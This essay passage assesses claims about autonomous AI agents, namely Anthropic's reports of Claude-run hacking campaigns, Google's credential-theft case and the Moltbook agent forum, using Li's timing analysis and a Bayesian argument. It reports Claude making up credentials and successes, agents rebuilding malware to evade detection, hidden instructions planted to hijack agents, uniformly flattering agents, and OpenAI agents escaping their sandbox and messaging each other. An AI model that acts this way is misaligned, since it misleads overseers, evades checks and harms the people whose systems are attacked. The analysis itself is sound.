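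Anthropic answered some of the objections. Klein said that the company had given the indicators privately to technology firms, research labs and other partners. Graham said that the attribution rested on the group's technical infrastructure, its choice of targets and its working hours, which followed the Chinese workday and national holidays. He also conceded that Claude had often made up credentials or successes, that a person had to approve key steps and that the attackers had used no fundamentally new techniques. The oath makes this account more credible, but it still came from the company. The nonprofit MITRE has since added the campaign to ATT&CK, its catalogue of attack methods, but the entry appears to follow Anthropic's description and so adds little independent support.

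Later cases have made the central claim more believable. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an intrusion that Google traced. The attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions, and the resulting agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the speed and independence new, but not the hacking technique. Google competes with Anthropic and found this case through its own work, so its findings corroborate the claim better than another report from Anthropic would.

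Anthropic also analysed 832 banned accounts and reported that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the method from the 2025 campaign has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to individuals. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, used agents to detect when security software flagged its malware and to rebuild the malware until the software no longer flagged it. Humans still set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

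This time Anthropic's report included indicators of compromise. Experts largely applauded it, according to Martin (2026) in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, although it gave no overall figures on misuse. Its cases are also the most notable ones Anthropic found, so they don't show what a typical attack looks like.

Outsiders still can't verify the 80–90% figure for 2025. The critics were right that Anthropic had published too little, and even "largely without human intervention" was too strong. But a company that dismissed AI-run attacks as mere marketing in November 2025 would have been badly prepared for 2026.

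### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". People around the world shared screenshots as evidence of what agents do when left alone.

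People were involved in the activity attributed to AI agents on Moltbook. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts ran the claimed 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site.

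Li then tried to estimate how many agents were acting alone. Most ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to look at the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment. Li therefore measured how regular each account's posts were:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

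An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. One with gaps of half an hour, half an hour, 1 hour and 14 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 1.4. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this standard, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

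These percentages are rough because Li had no accounts known to be human-prompted to check the method against, and 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify. The method can also miss agents that work alone. If an agent has an even chance of posting each time it wakes, its CoV will be about 0.7 without human help, so the method will put it in the middle group.

Li also traced six viral themes to their first posts and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the accounts, and four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Li's other main evidence is that most of the themes became much rarer after a shutdown, when people had to reconnect their agents. Posts against humanity fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%. But Li describes the restart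 inconsistently. In one passage the human-run accounts return first, and in another the scheduled agents resume before them. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but gives start and end times about 68 hours apart.

The open database and the fake screenshots discredit the original story even without Li's percentages. Later studies also support a more modest view of the agents' independence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, though some leave the agent more freedom than others. It also found that people got around the site's checks to run spam campaigns and plant hidden instructions for other agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that the amount of posting and spam changed when the agents' instructions changed, but their flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not.

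That difference helps to assign responsibility. If an agent floods a forum with spam because of its instructions, the person who wrote them can stop it, and the site can limit how often accounts post. If every agent flatters its readers whatever its instructions, the model's developer has to fix it. A reader who sees a headline about agents "deciding" to turn against humanity has no reason to look for the person, site or developer who could act. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission made a similar point when he compared agents to tools.

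Moltbook also posed more ordinary security risks. Its open database exposed about 1.5 million keys for controlling agents, and another research group found hidden instructions meant to hijack agents in 2.6% of the content it examined. For an owner who had connected an agent to a private email account, these risks were more serious than Crustafarianism. Many readers probably heard only about the religion, although nobody appears to have measured this.

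Even by Li's standard, about 1,500 Moltbook accounts posted on a regular schedule, and a very large number of agents read and answered one another's posts, so it would be just as wrong to dismiss everything on the site as staged by people. Moltbook also does not show that agents communicate only when people prompt them. The OpenAI agents that escaped their sandbox in July 2026 exchanged messages even though they should have had no contact.

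### When scepticism outlasts its reasons

Someone who has seen many exaggerated claims has good reason to doubt the next one. But past exaggeration should only set the starting point. In an invented example, a security manager thinks that one in five claims about AI-run attacks is true. Independent investigators confirm 60% of the true claims and mistakenly confirm 5% of the false ones. If they confirm a new claim, the chance that it is true rises from 20% to

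$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 75\%$$

A manager who stays at 20% after the confirmation is making as serious a mistake as one who believed the claim immediately.

Agents also improve so quickly that an accurate criticism can become misleading within months. In November 2025, Murray doubted that attackers could get Claude Code to work as reliably as Anthropic implied. This was reasonable, since Claude had often reported successes it hadn't achieved. But Murray also warned that it would be foolish to assume AI hacking would stay weak. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

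People who follow the subject closely can make this mistake too. They may remember that AI slowed programmers down by 19%, or that the best agent completed 30% of tasks in a simulated company. Those results are real, but they came from weaker models. Even vendors' own claims can be too low. METR, for example, judged that Anthropic had understated how much its research was speeding up.

Underrating agents can also do harm. A company that redoes all the work of an agent that rarely errs wastes money, and one that ignores AI-run attacks may not repair its systems in time. Precautions can make sense even to a sceptic. If a hospital thinks there is only a 20% chance of an AI-run break-in that would cost it $1 million, its expected loss is $200,000, so a $50,000 repair that would prevent the break-in is still worth buying.
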